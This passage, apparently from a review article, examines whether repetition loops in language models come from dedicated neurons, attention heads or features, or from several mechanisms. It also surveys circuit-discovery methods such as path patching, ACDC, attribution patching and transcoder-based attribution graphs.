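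In Qwen3-8B, the activations of some features rose sharply around the onset of repetition and stayed high. The plotted feature stayed near zero in a response without repetition. Suppressing these features on texts prone to looping reduced repetition, and amplifying them on normal texts increased it. These results support the claim that natural loops depend on features better than Yao and colleagues' results do, though a comparison with random directions would make the evidence stronger.

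The Qwen team expected harmful and harmless repetition to involve different features, but found that the features active in harmful repetition were also active when the model repeated a question on request or copied the options of a multiple-choice test. High activation alone therefore can't explain why one text loops while another copies a passage and moves on, so something else must determine whether the repetition ends. Because the features are shared, the team decided against training the model to suppress them. Instead, they used steering to produce looping answers, so that training could penalise the loops themselves.

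Like Hiraoka and Inui's neuron score, comparing the first and last occurrences could miss a feature that only briefly helped start the loop.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

If features are the right unit, lists of them should be more stable than lists of neurons, but Yao and colleagues' lists are not very stable. In layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, they found 31 different repetition features across three sets of questions, and only three of the features appeared for more than one set. Two of those appeared for all three sets, and both concern names. Some of the variation may come from the threshold and the sampling of questions, but the lists do not yet identify a common repetition feature.

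The features also vary with the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders of several sizes and found that the largest had many more reproducible features than the smallest, but that they were a smaller share of its total. It found matches for 470 of the 512 features in the smallest (92%) and 17,856 of the 32,768 in the largest (54%).

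This problem may matter less for important features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, whereas removing a single unstable one has little effect. Different autoencoders also tend to find the same small group of dimensions but divide it into different features. Such a group could represent repetition, in which case the individual features would differ between autoencoders but cover the same space. Repeating the Qwen search with several independently trained autoencoders would test this.

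Size can also change what a feature means. Barez and colleagues describe a problem called absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because a feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. A "names" feature could similarly absorb part of a general repetition feature. That might explain why Yao and colleagues found features for names and dates instead of one for repetition, but they did not test for absorption.

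### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and any part of the mechanism in the remaining error is missing from the list of features. A small error also doesn't guarantee that the features are right. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of those features.

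On real activations, autoencoders with part of the autoencoder fixed at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better for causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). A readable description and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

The Qwen team trained its autoencoders without activations of extreme size, which in Qwen3-8B occurred mostly at the first token. Yona and colleagues found that long runs of a single word produce the same kind of extreme activations in LLaMA-2. If Qwen models behave similarly, these autoencoders may represent such runs poorly.

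Researchers can also find a repetition direction without an autoencoder, by taking the difference between the average residual stream before many loops begin and the average after. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites earlier work in which directions found by subtracting averages steered models better than autoencoder features did. If a repetition direction computed from loops about constellations also controlled loops about television episodes, that would support the idea of a distributed repetition feature, however any autoencoder divides up the space.

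### The connections a list of features lacks

Neither Yao and colleagues nor the Qwen team identifies which components activate their repetition features or which components respond to them, so their lists of features, like lists of neurons, are not circuits.

The first half of the gap is easy to state mathematically. Let $g_i$ be the row of the encoder that detects feature $i$ in layer $\ell$. Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the input to the feature is a sum too. Leaving out constant terms,

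$$g_i^\top h_\ell = g_i^\top h_0 + \sum_{m \le \ell}\Big(\sum_r g_i^\top \Delta h_{m,r} + \sum_n a_{m,n}\, g_i^\top w_{m,n}\Big)$$

Each term is the direct contribution of one head or neuron. If induction heads detect the loop and affect the output directly, their terms should grow after the onset. If they act through neurons instead, the neurons' terms should grow, and the researcher would have to trace those neurons' inputs.

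Liu and Deng multiply a feature's decoder vector by the query and key weights of each head in the next layer. The results indicate whether the feature changes which positions a head attends to, or how much attention the feature's own position receives. The weights show only a possible connection, so an intervention is needed to show that a head responds to the feature during a loop.

Features can also depend on one another, which a list of individual features doesn't show. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen3-1.7B that they could suppress one at a time without damaging the model's recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the residual stream equally. If repetition features can replace one another in the same way, suppressing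 each one separately would make all of them look unnecessary.

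## The view that there are several mechanisms, or no defined circuit

Two loops with exactly the same words could have different causes, whereas the accounts so far each explain repetition by one mechanism, made of neurons, heads or features. A model may repeat a sentence because its prompt already contains several copies, or because it assigns no other continuation a high probability. Components that matter in one case may then be irrelevant in the other.

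Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested this possibility in *Repetitions Are Not All Alike*. In version 1 (April 2025), they conclude that at least partly independent mechanisms can produce repetition. In version 2 (November 2025), they make the stronger claim that prompted repetition relies on a dedicated network of attention heads, while natural repetition "lacks a defined circuitry". If they are right, the circuit that Hiraoka and Inui asked about may exist only for prompted repetition.

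### The same sequence with and without its original context

Mahaut and Franzon worked mainly with Pythia-1.4b, one of a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same collection of texts, the Pile. They gave the model passages from the Pile and let it continue them greedily, and 82.5% of the passages led to a loop. For the prompted condition, they removed the original passage and gave the model the repeated sequence itself, which it then repeated every time.

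In one example, the natural prompt was "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download". The model continued with a similar line for another title, "Mortal Kombat: Legacy", and repeated that line. In the prompted condition, the "Mortal Kombat" line was the prompt, and the model produced the same loop. The repeated words are therefore identical in the two conditions, and only the text before them differs. If loops in ordinary prose were instead compared with repeated strings of random tokens, which many studies of induction heads use, both the repeated words and the text before them would differ.

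To find out which heads support a loop, they needed a measure that ignores heads that simply make many tokens more probable. Their contrast score compares the next token of the cycle, $t$, with the most probable token that would break the cycle, $b$. Leaving out normalisation, the score of head $r$ in layer $\ell$ can be written as

$$c_{\ell,r} = (u_t - u_b)^\top\,\Delta h_{\ell,r}$$

where, as before, $\Delta h_{\ell,r}$ is the head's output and $u_v$ is the direction that raises the logit of token $v$. A head that adds 2.0 to the logit of "Kombat" and 0.5 to that of its strongest rival scores 1.5. A head that adds 2.0 to both scores zero, and a head with a negative score favours leaving the loop.

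### Differences in confidence, heads and sampled text

The two conditions differed on all three of the measures in version 1.

| Measure | Natural repetition | Prompted repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the next token | High from the early cycles | Low at first, with a marked rise around the second cycle |
| Attention heads | Many heads across the network, active early | A few strongly active heads, with growing opposition from others |
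| Text under top-p sampling | Still tends to loop, but often repeats something else | Matches the greedy loop closely once the prompt contains several cycles |

Mahaut and Franzon interpret the natural pattern as broad support from the preceding passage for the repeated token. They suggest that without such a passage, the model falls back on copying earlier tokens, which starts once there is enough repeated text to trigger particular heads. They are unsure what the opposing heads in the prompted condition do, but suggest that these heads may suppress competing continuations.

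The confidence curves are weaker evidence for two mechanisms than they look. The natural prompts come from the collection Pythia was trained on, so some of the early confidence may come from memorised text. A natural passage can also make a token more probable for reasons unrelated to repetition, in which case the same copying mechanism will start from a higher probability and produce a different curve.

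The sampling test varied the top-p threshold and the number of cycles already in the prompt. It measured how often the output still repeated and how closely its cycles matched the greedy ones on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words two texts share. With only a few cycles in the prompt and a top-p threshold below 0.5, nearly all outputs still looped, but their similarity to the greedy cycles fell below 0.5 in both the prompted and natural conditions, and below 0.25 in the natural one. With more cycles in the prompt, the prompted loops became almost fixed, while the natural ones continued to vary.

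The paper is less consistent about how many natural loops remain under sampling. The results section says sampling has little effect on their number, but the discussion says natural prompts led to a lower proportion of repetitions. The finding that the repeated words change is more reliable.

In the "Justice League" example, with a threshold of 0.2, the model stopped writing about "Mortal Kombat" and instead repeated the line from its own prompt. This is also copying, but from a different source. The natural prompt contains more text to copy than the prompted one, so a single copying mechanism could produce more varied loops there. This is only one example, and checking how often the new loops reuse words from the passage would show whether it is typical.

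At a threshold of 0.2, top-p sampling can depart from greedy decoding only where the most probable token has a probability below 0.2. The two outputs in the example differ from their first word, so the model was already very uncertain before it had repeated anything. Some of the variation in natural loops may therefore arise before the loop begins, and we may learn little from it about what sustains the loop.

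### What version 2 adds

In version 1 of their paper, Mahaut and Franzon left open how repetition emerges during training. In version 2, they report that the heads behind prompted repetition specialise gradually during training, whereas natural repetition emerges early. They also report that in natural loops, the heads attend disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. They take this as a sign that the model falls back on repetition when it can't retrieve relevant context.

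The early start of natural repetition does not by itself distinguish it from copying, because induction heads also form early. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when these heads appear, regardless of model size. The timing of natural loops and induction heads needs to be compared within the same model. If the loops appear before the heads, the heads can't be responsible for those first loops. If they appear at about the same time, the timing would support a shared mechanism.

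Even if natural repetition comes first in training, it could depend on copying later. Some researchers suspect that networks learn simple, global patterns before complex ones, and that repetition is one of the simple ones. A partly trained model might loop because it has learned little beyond which words are common. A fully trained model could produce the same kind of loop using attention heads that the partly trained model lacked.

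The attention to low-information tokens also has several possible explanations. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is useful. It often attends to the first token, the attention sink that Yona and colleagues studied. Heads that attend to such tokens during a loop may contribute little, while neurons or a few other heads produce the repeated token. This would fit the claim that natural repetition has no dedicated attention heads, but not the broader claim that it has no circuit.

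By the middle layers, the residual stream at a low-information token, such as a comma or line break, also contains whatever earlier heads have written there, which may include information about the whole preceding line. A head that reads this information would appear to attend only to punctuation. To rule this out, a researcher would have to replace the information at those positions and see whether the loop continues.

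### Training data, model size and comparisons between models

If natural and prompted repetition arise separately in training, they may also depend on different properties of the training data. This is hard to test by comparing finished models, because they differ in more than their data. In tests by Duan and colleagues, a small distilled model looped far more often than Claude Opus 4.1, but the two models differ in size, data, architecture and later training, any of which could explain the gap.

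The Pythia models share their training data, so differences in data can't explain why the smallest one repeats more. Natural passages led to repetition in 98.9% of cases for the 70-million-parameter model, 82.5% for the 1.4-billion model and 83.1% for the 6.9-billion model. Mahaut and Franzon take the figures as confirmation that smaller and less extensively trained models repeat more often, but only the smallest model's higher rate supports this. The 0.6-point gap between the two larger models is well within chance, given that the largest was tested on 1,000 passages.

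Across five datasets from different domains, researchers found a strong correlation between the amount of repetition in the training text and the amount in the text that models generated. The datasets also differ in topic and style, so the correlation alone doesn't show a causal effect. The researchers then tested the role of data more directly by training models while randomly blocking attention to repeated words, which reduced repetition in the output. This suggests that models partly learn to loop from ordinary repetition in human writing, even though people rarely write the same sentence many times in a row.

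Aoyama and colleagues found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the second token follows the first. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) removed the training incentive to copy, using a method called HAPAX, and their models' accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences fell by 66%.

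Given these studies, it is misleading to ask whether repetition comes from the data or the weights, because training data affects later behaviour through the weights. Comparing models can show that size or data matters, but not which heads and neurons produce a loop, since two models could loop equally often through different mechanisms or at different rates through the same mechanism.

The HAPAX models could nevertheless help to decide whether repetition has one mechanism or several. Continuing random sequences is a form of prompted repetition, and the models' 66% drop on this task shows that it depends heavily on learned copying. If Mahaut and Franzon's account is right, natural loops in these models should be much less affected, whereas if both kinds of repetition share a copying mechanism, natural loops should become rarer too.

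### Repetition as a fallback

Version 2 describes natural repetition as a fallback, an idea that Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) developed in *From Loops to Oops*. In their account, a model that lacks the knowledge to continue correctly falls back on repetition, degenerate text (which has little content but does not repeat exactly) or hallucinations (false statements that sound plausible).

A comparison of models from the same families found that those with fewer parameters or less training tend to repeat themselves, more advanced ones tend towards degenerate text, and the most advanced tend towards hallucinations. The order reverses within a single output, where a model that began by inventing facts may produce degenerate text and finally a loop as its uncertainty grows. Random sampling reduced repetition but increased hallucinations, so fewer loops do not necessarily mean better answers.

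The smallest Gemma 4 model's list of constellations follows this pattern. It was mostly right until the model began repeating "Volans". Running out of names it could retrieve may have triggered the loop. This would also explain why the same model can loop when listing constellations but finish a list of US states.

The fallback account can be consistent with the confidence curves, which show high confidence from the early cycles of natural loops, because a model can be uncertain about the answer but confident about the next token. It may be unable to name another constellation and still assign a high probability to "Volans", because nothing else competes with it. In the "Justice League" example, the next token was very uncertain before the loop started. A good test of the fallback account would therefore measure uncertainty before the first cycle, not inside the loop.

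Ivgi and colleagues explain when models repeat themselves, but not which components produce the repetition. The fallback could itself be a copying circuit. A researcher who had worked on interpretability at Redwood Research suggests a version of this idea in a forum post, *Some common confusion about induction heads*. He or she suspects that some heads process context in complex ways and use induction only when the context contains nothing else they can use.

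The post also describes the usual behavioural definition of induction heads as incomplete because it is based on repeated random tokens. A head can do little with random tokens except copy them, so this test may reveal only part of its role. Researchers have since found that induction heads use different attention strategies on repeating patterns and change them systematically with the context. A head could therefore appear to specialise in copying during prompted repetition but do something else at the start of a natural loop.

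### Loops of ideas in reasoning models

Reasoning models can get stuck without repeating a sentence. A model may try a substitution in an equation, reject it when it fails, and then try it again in different words. Duan and colleagues traced many loops to such impasses, which occur before any text repeats exactly.

Strict copying by an induction head can't explain that earlier stage, in which the model returns to the same failed step in a new sentence. Heads that match by category, as Crosbie and Shutova found in Llama-3-8B, could contribute. Another explanation requires no mechanism for repetition. If each failed attempt leaves the model with the same problem and still without the missing step, its ordinary process of choosing what to try next may lead back to the same idea.

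This is the most plausible case of repetition without a dedicated circuit. The model would be using the same components it always uses to solve problems, and ablating them would disrupt its reasoning as well as the repetition. The exact copying that often follows could still have a specific mechanism. Only this later stage meets the definition of a repetition loop, so a circuit for repetitive text could exist without explaining what caused the impasse.

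### Why a circuit could look diffuse

Researchers who expect to find a circuit can reply that Mahaut and Franzon's head scores are not designed to reveal one. The contrast score, as written above, counts only what a head adds directly to the logits. Suppose a head directly adds 0.2 to the repeated token's lead and also raises a later neuron's activation by 3. If each unit of that activation adds 1.5 to the lead, the head adds 4.7 in total, but its score is only 0.2. In a circuit where heads act mostly through neurons, all the heads could have low scores.

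Averaging could also hide several small circuits. Pythia-1.4b has 384 attention heads, and its natural loops include download pages, lists, code and prose. If each kind of loop depended on its own few heads, an average over all loops would show weak activity in many heads. The prompted condition removes the passages that made the loops different, so its average might look sparser for that reason alone. Different Gemma 4 models needed different edits, which is also compatible with several small circuits. To look for such circuits, researchers could group loops by their head scores before averaging.

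The contrast score also depends on the rival token. After a passage about films, the strongest rival to "Kombat" may be another film title, so a head that promotes film titles in general would raise both tokens and score near zero. With no passage, the rival may be a common word, and the same head would score highly. The score may therefore be based on different comparisons in the two conditions, even though the repeated words are the same.

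Ablation would measure the indirect effects that this score leaves out, but it can miss components that have backups. In models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-7B, later layers partly compensate when a head is removed, by amounts that vary by head. If ablating heads one at a time reveals no important ones, that is therefore weak evidence that no circuit exists.

Diffuse scores are expected whether or not natural repetition has a circuit, so none of this is evidence for one. Researchers could support the claim that there is no circuit by showing that removing any small group of heads and neurons has little effect on natural loops, even with likely backups disabled, and that the effect grows with the number of components removed, whichever ones they are. Neither version's published conclusions are based on such a test.

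### A handover to copying after about two cycles

Natural and prompted repetition could also start differently but end up using the same mechanism. Under this handover hypothesis, the passage first leads the model into repetition through many components. Copying heads take over once the text contains about two cycles, which gives them enough to match.

A calculation shows how one copying mechanism could produce both confidence curves. Suppose only two tokens are candidates, the repeated one and its rival. The passage gives the repeated token a lead of 3 logits in the natural condition and none in the prompted condition. Copying adds the same amount to the repeated token's lead in both conditions, and this amount grows with each cycle.

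| Cycles so far | Lead from copying | Probability, natural | Probability, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |

The natural loop has a high probability from the start, while the prompted one rises sharply at the second cycle. An example with invented numbers shows that differences in the early cycles don't require different mechanisms in the later ones. If 60 heads supply the lead from the passage and together contribute 3 logits, while two copying heads contribute 1, the natural condition will also look diffuse at first. By the third cycle in this example, the two copying heads contribute twice as much as all the others.

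Several observations in version 1 support a handover. In the prompted condition, confidence rises around the second cycle, which Mahaut and Franzon attribute to specific heads becoming active. Confidence in the two conditions later converges at a high level. They suggest that the mechanisms may become more similar in later cycles, as the model relies more on the repeated text and less on what came before it.

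The clearest evidence comes from Pythia-70m, which depends strongly on the same two heads in natural and prompted repetition. Both heads suddenly become more active at the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon connect this to a delayed overlap between the heads in Pythia-1.4b. However, Pythia-70m is the smallest model, repeats the most and produces very short cycles, so it may be a poor guide to larger models. Mahaut and Franzon note that natural and prompted repetition resemble each other more in Pythia-70m than in the bigger models.

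In GPT-2, specific heads can matter for repeated natural text too. Researchers compared people's guesses of the next word with GPT-2's on five texts that repeated a passage. The guesses agreed closely the first time but diverged once the passage repeated. The researchers traced the divergence to particular attention heads in a middle layer, and making those heads favour recent words brought the model's guesses closer to people's. The repetition was in the prompt, so this doesn't show that the same heads sustain loops that arise naturally, but it does show that these heads can also affect predictions on meaningful text.

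Two findings fit the hypothesis less well. First, head activity stabilises or falls in the later cycles, whereas the contribution of copying heads should grow or at least stay high. It may be that a combined circuit of heads and neurons takes over, or that the activity of the early heads falls by more than that of the copying heads rises. Second, natural loops still varied under sampling when the prompt contained several cycles. If copying had fully taken over by then, they should have become as fixed as prompted loops.

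The evidence from larger models is limited. For Pythia-6.9b, Mahaut and Franzon examined heads over at most six cycles and used reduced numerical precision, which they warn makes the results harder to interpret. They again found hints that activity is diffuse in the natural condition and sparse in the prompted one, but six cycles may be too few to show where the two conditions converge.

The timing of a handover would also affect which neurons researchers find. Cycles in most of the Pythia models average about 25 tokens. Hiraoka and Inui's window covers the 30 tokens after the onset. With 25-token cycles, that is the second cycle and the first five tokens of the third. If copying takes over only after two complete cycles, most of the window comes before the handover, and their ranking would favour neurons involved in the transition over those that sustain a long loop.

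This hypothesis can be tested against the view that there are two independent mechanisms. If it is correct, disabling the heads found in prompted repetition should have little effect on whether a natural loop begins, but should make it much easier for the model to leave the loop from the third cycle on. If natural loops continued just as strongly without those heads, even after ten or twenty cycles, Mahaut and Franzon's stronger claim would be much more convincing.

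## Methods for finding circuits that join heads and neurons

Testing the handover hypothesis, or any account in which heads act through neurons, requires measuring the connection between the heads and the neurons. Mahaut and Franzon's contrast score counts only what a head adds directly to the logits, and the joint ablation of heads and neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B measured only the model's final answer. Better-suited methods exist, but most of the research behind them concerns behaviours other than repetition.

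### Reading the connection from weights and activations

The cheapest method involves no intervention. A researcher can split a neuron's input into one term for each earlier component, just as with a feature's input. Let $v_n$ be the input weights of neuron $n$. The output of head $r$ at the current position is $\sum_j \alpha_j W_{OV}\,x_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to position $j$ and $x_j$ is the normalised stream there. Leaving out constant terms, the head adds this much to the neuron's input:

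$$c_{r\to n} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j \alpha_j\; v_n^\top W_{OV}\,x_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the number by which the model divides the residual stream before passing it to the MLP. The product $v_n^\top W_{OV}$ is the same for every text and determines what kind of information the head can pass to the neuron. The other factors determine what the head passes for a particular text.

Suppose that after "I love oranges . I love" an induction head gives 90% of its attention to "oranges" and 10% to the first token. If $v_n^\top W_{OV}\,x_j$ is 4 for "oranges" and −1 for the first token, the sum is $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 1 = 3.5$. Dividing by $\sigma = 2$ gives 1.75, which is the amount the head adds to the neuron's input. If no other head adds more than 0.2, this head is the neuron's main direct source of information about earlier tokens. If induction heads activate the repetition neurons, the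 terms from those heads should grow after a loop starts, along with the neurons' activations.

Normalisation complicates the calculation because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, including the head's own output. Suppose everything else in the stream contributes 6 before the division. The neuron's input is then $(6 + 3.5)/2 = 4.75$, and the formula predicts that removing the head will lower it by 1.75. But removing the head may also shrink the stream. If $\sigma$ drops to 1.6, the new input is $6/1.6 = 3.75$, so the input actually falls by only 1.

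In models such as Llama and Gemma, each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream with different input weights. A head can affect either value, so the researcher needs two decompositions, and the effects do not simply add up.

A connection with a large term may still not matter, because the neuron may have little influence on the loop or another component may cancel its effect. The formula also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a head acts on the neuron through a second head.

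### Path patching

To find out whether a connection matters, the researcher has to change it and leave the rest of the model alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for this purpose. (This is a different group from those who studied machine translation and induction head toxicity.)

"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. On average, the model's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. As a reference, the paper uses the same sentences with three unrelated names, which leave no single correct answer.

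Path patching measures how a sending head affects a receiving component. The researcher runs the model on both sentences and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the original sentence again, but gives the receiver the input it would have had if only the sender's output had come from the reference sentence. The other heads between sender and receiver keep their original outputs, and the model computes everything after the receiver as usual. If the lead of "Mary" falls, the path from sender to receiver carried information that contributed to that lead.

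Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, then four heads that steer the first three away from "John", and then the heads that provide input to those four. The full circuit has 26 heads.

Some of these are induction heads, but here they pass on where "John" first appeared instead of copying the next token. When Wang and colleagues replaced this position information in the outputs of the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads, the lead fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the four steering heads. Replacing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. An induction head active in a loop could likewise matter because of how a later component uses its output, which a score for direct copying would miss.

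The experiments reveal little about neurons, however. Wang and colleagues let the patched signal pass through MLPs on its way to the receiver, so an edge between two heads may run through neurons. Removing any single MLP after the first left performance good, but removing all of these MLPs together made the model fail the task. Neurons must therefore contribute, but the circuit doesn't show which ones.

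For repetition, the receiver could be a single neuron. If $z_n$ is its normal input during the loop, and $\Delta h_r$ and $\Delta h_r'$ are the head's outputs on the looping and reference texts, the patched input is

$$z_n' = z_n + \frac{1}{\sigma}\,v_n^\top(\Delta h_r' - \Delta h_r)$$

with $\sigma$ held fixed. The resulting change in the lead of the loop token is the effect of the direct edge. To include relayed effects, the researcher would also let the components between the head and the neuron respond.

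A researcher could test the proposed cascade directly in LLaMA-3.1-8B by patching all the edges from the 31 induction heads to the 250 late repetition neurons, then comparing the effect with that of patching the heads' entire output. If the edges account for most of the full effect, the heads act mainly through those neurons, but if they account for little, the cascade is at most a minor part of how the heads act.

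The test works only if the researcher already has candidates. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 heads and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and a head can feed any neuron in its own layer or a later one, which gives about 242 million possible edges from heads to neurons. Patching them separately takes at least one model run per edge for each prompt.

### Automated search with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph of the model and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries removing each incoming edge by replacing what the edge carries with its value on a reference prompt. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current subgraph and $H_{\text{new}}$ the subgraph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

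$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the subgraph's predictions differ from the model's. A larger threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

In one test of ACDC, GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Conmy and colleagues also tested it on induction, with prompts such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which the model should complete with "ley". ACDC's circuits of more than 20 edges matched the model's predictions slightly better than those from two other search methods.

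On the induction task, the result also depended on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. Redundancy is one possible cause. If either of two heads is enough to keep a loop going, removing whichever one ACDC tests first changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. ACDC then keeps the other head because the loop now depends on it.

ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran it on the "Mary" task, it recovered such heads only at very small thresholds. A search for a repetition circuit could therefore find the heads that copy but miss the heads and neurons that suppress copying.

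### Estimating edges with gradients

ACDC still needs a run of the model for every edge it tries. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effects of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and reference prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as the researcher swaps one output for the other.

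*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC overall. But on a task about completing Python documentation, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patching and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. EAP can still find a circuit despite this if it ranks the most important edges near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain, which worked better than EAP alone.

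The estimate can fail badly when a neuron is saturated. GPT-2's neurons use an activation function called GELU, which is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. Suppose a neuron lowers the loop token's lead by 1.5 logits for each unit of activation. During the loop, an induction head keeps the neuron switched off by holding its input at −4. If the head's output were replaced with its output on a reference text, the neuron's input would be +2.

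Real patching turns the neuron on. Its activation rises from almost 0 to 1.95, and the loop token's lead falls by 2.9 logits. EAP instead uses the slope of GELU at −4, which is about −0.0005. With the lead in place of the loss, its estimate is

$$6 \times (-0.0005) \times (-1.5) \approx +0.005$$

EAP therefore scores one of the most important edges in this circuit at almost zero, and even gets the sign wrong.

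Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the problem by averaging the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients, which Wang, Li and colleagues used to find repetition neurons in translation:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

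Here $e$ and $e'$ are the token encodings of the original and reference prompts, so the model runs on blends of the two. In the example, it is simpler to blend the neuron's input directly. Five steps from +2 to −4 give an average slope of 0.215 and an estimate of −1.9 logits. This estimate is still too small, but it is large enough to put the edge on a shortlist, and more steps bring it closer to −2.9.

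Attention can saturate too. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that many of the components that gradient scores missed were attention queries and keys. If a head already gives 99% of its attention to one token, a small change to its query makes almost no difference, but a large change could redirect the head entirely. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes afterwards. This matters for repetition because an induction head with many matching copies may be saturated in this way.

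They also found that scores for whole components can fail when opposing effects nearly cancel. For example, if a head adds 2 logits to the loop token directly and removes 1.9 through a damping neuron, its total effect is 0.1, and a 5% error in the estimate of the indirect effect would be about as large. Scoring the two edges separately avoids this particular cancellation, which is a good reason to search for a repetition circuit edge by edge.

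*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes how EAP computes the gradient, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for curvature. But using curvature at the starting point alone would not fix the estimate for the saturated neuron, because GELU is so flat at −4 that the estimate would only rise from 0.005 to about 0.055.

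Gradient scores are therefore most useful for choosing which edges to patch. Kramár and colleagues actually patch the highest-scoring components, then patch random groups of the rest to put a statistical limit on how much the scores missed. A search for head–neuron connections would need both steps because there are 242 million possible edges.

### Graphs whose nodes are features

If repetition is spread over many neurons, features may be better nodes than single neurons. Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are features from sparse autoencoders. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes the edges as directed dependencies between features. Researchers can score these edges with gradients, as in EAP, then confirm the most important ones by intervening. Such a circuit might run from a feature for "this token has appeared before", through one for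 "this text is repeating", to the loop token.

A transcoder is a sparse network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. It shows how the MLP turns one set of features into another, whereas an autoencoder only represents activations at one point in the model. Each transcoder feature has input weights and an output direction, like a neuron, but only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret.

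Connections between transcoder features are easy to compute. Suppose feature $i$ is active with strength $f_i$ at an earlier position $p$ and writes in direction $d_i$. Feature $j$, in a later layer at the current position, has input weights $g_j$. Leaving out normalisation, the contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ through one head is

$$A_{i \to j} = f_i\;\alpha_p\; g_j^\top W_{OV}\, d_i$$

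This is the earlier formula for a head and a neuron, with features in place of the neuron and the residual stream. Adding up these terms over features and positions shows where a repetition feature's input came from.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used connections like these to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced a particular token on a particular prompt. Most of the nodes are transcoder features. The others are the input tokens, the output and an error term for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. Attention heads only carry information along the edges, so they are not nodes themselves.

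The calculation holds the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at their values on the prompt. This makes each feature's input a sum of earlier contributions, but it leaves out how the heads' attention was determined. That is the most important step in an induction circuit. The previous-token head records at "oranges" that it follows "love", which raises the induction head's attention to "oranges". Because $\alpha_p$ is fixed, the graph shows that information from "oranges" reached the output, but not that the previous-token head caused the induction head to attend there.

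To recover this step, researchers can split the attention score into pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position:

$$s_p = \sum_{i,k} f_i(\text{now})\,f_k(p)\;d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_k$$

A large term in the attention score that pairs "the current token is love" with "the previous token was love" would show why the head attended to "oranges". Path patching can test the same step, because it can patch a head's queries, keys and values separately, as Wang and colleagues did.

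A transcoder replaces the MLP, so its features may not correspond to any of the repetition neurons that Hiraoka and Inui found. Even a convincing path from a head to a repetition feature only describes the model with the transcoder in place. To show that the original model works the same way, researchers have to intervene in it and check that the predicted changes occur.

### Splitting the weights or training sparser models

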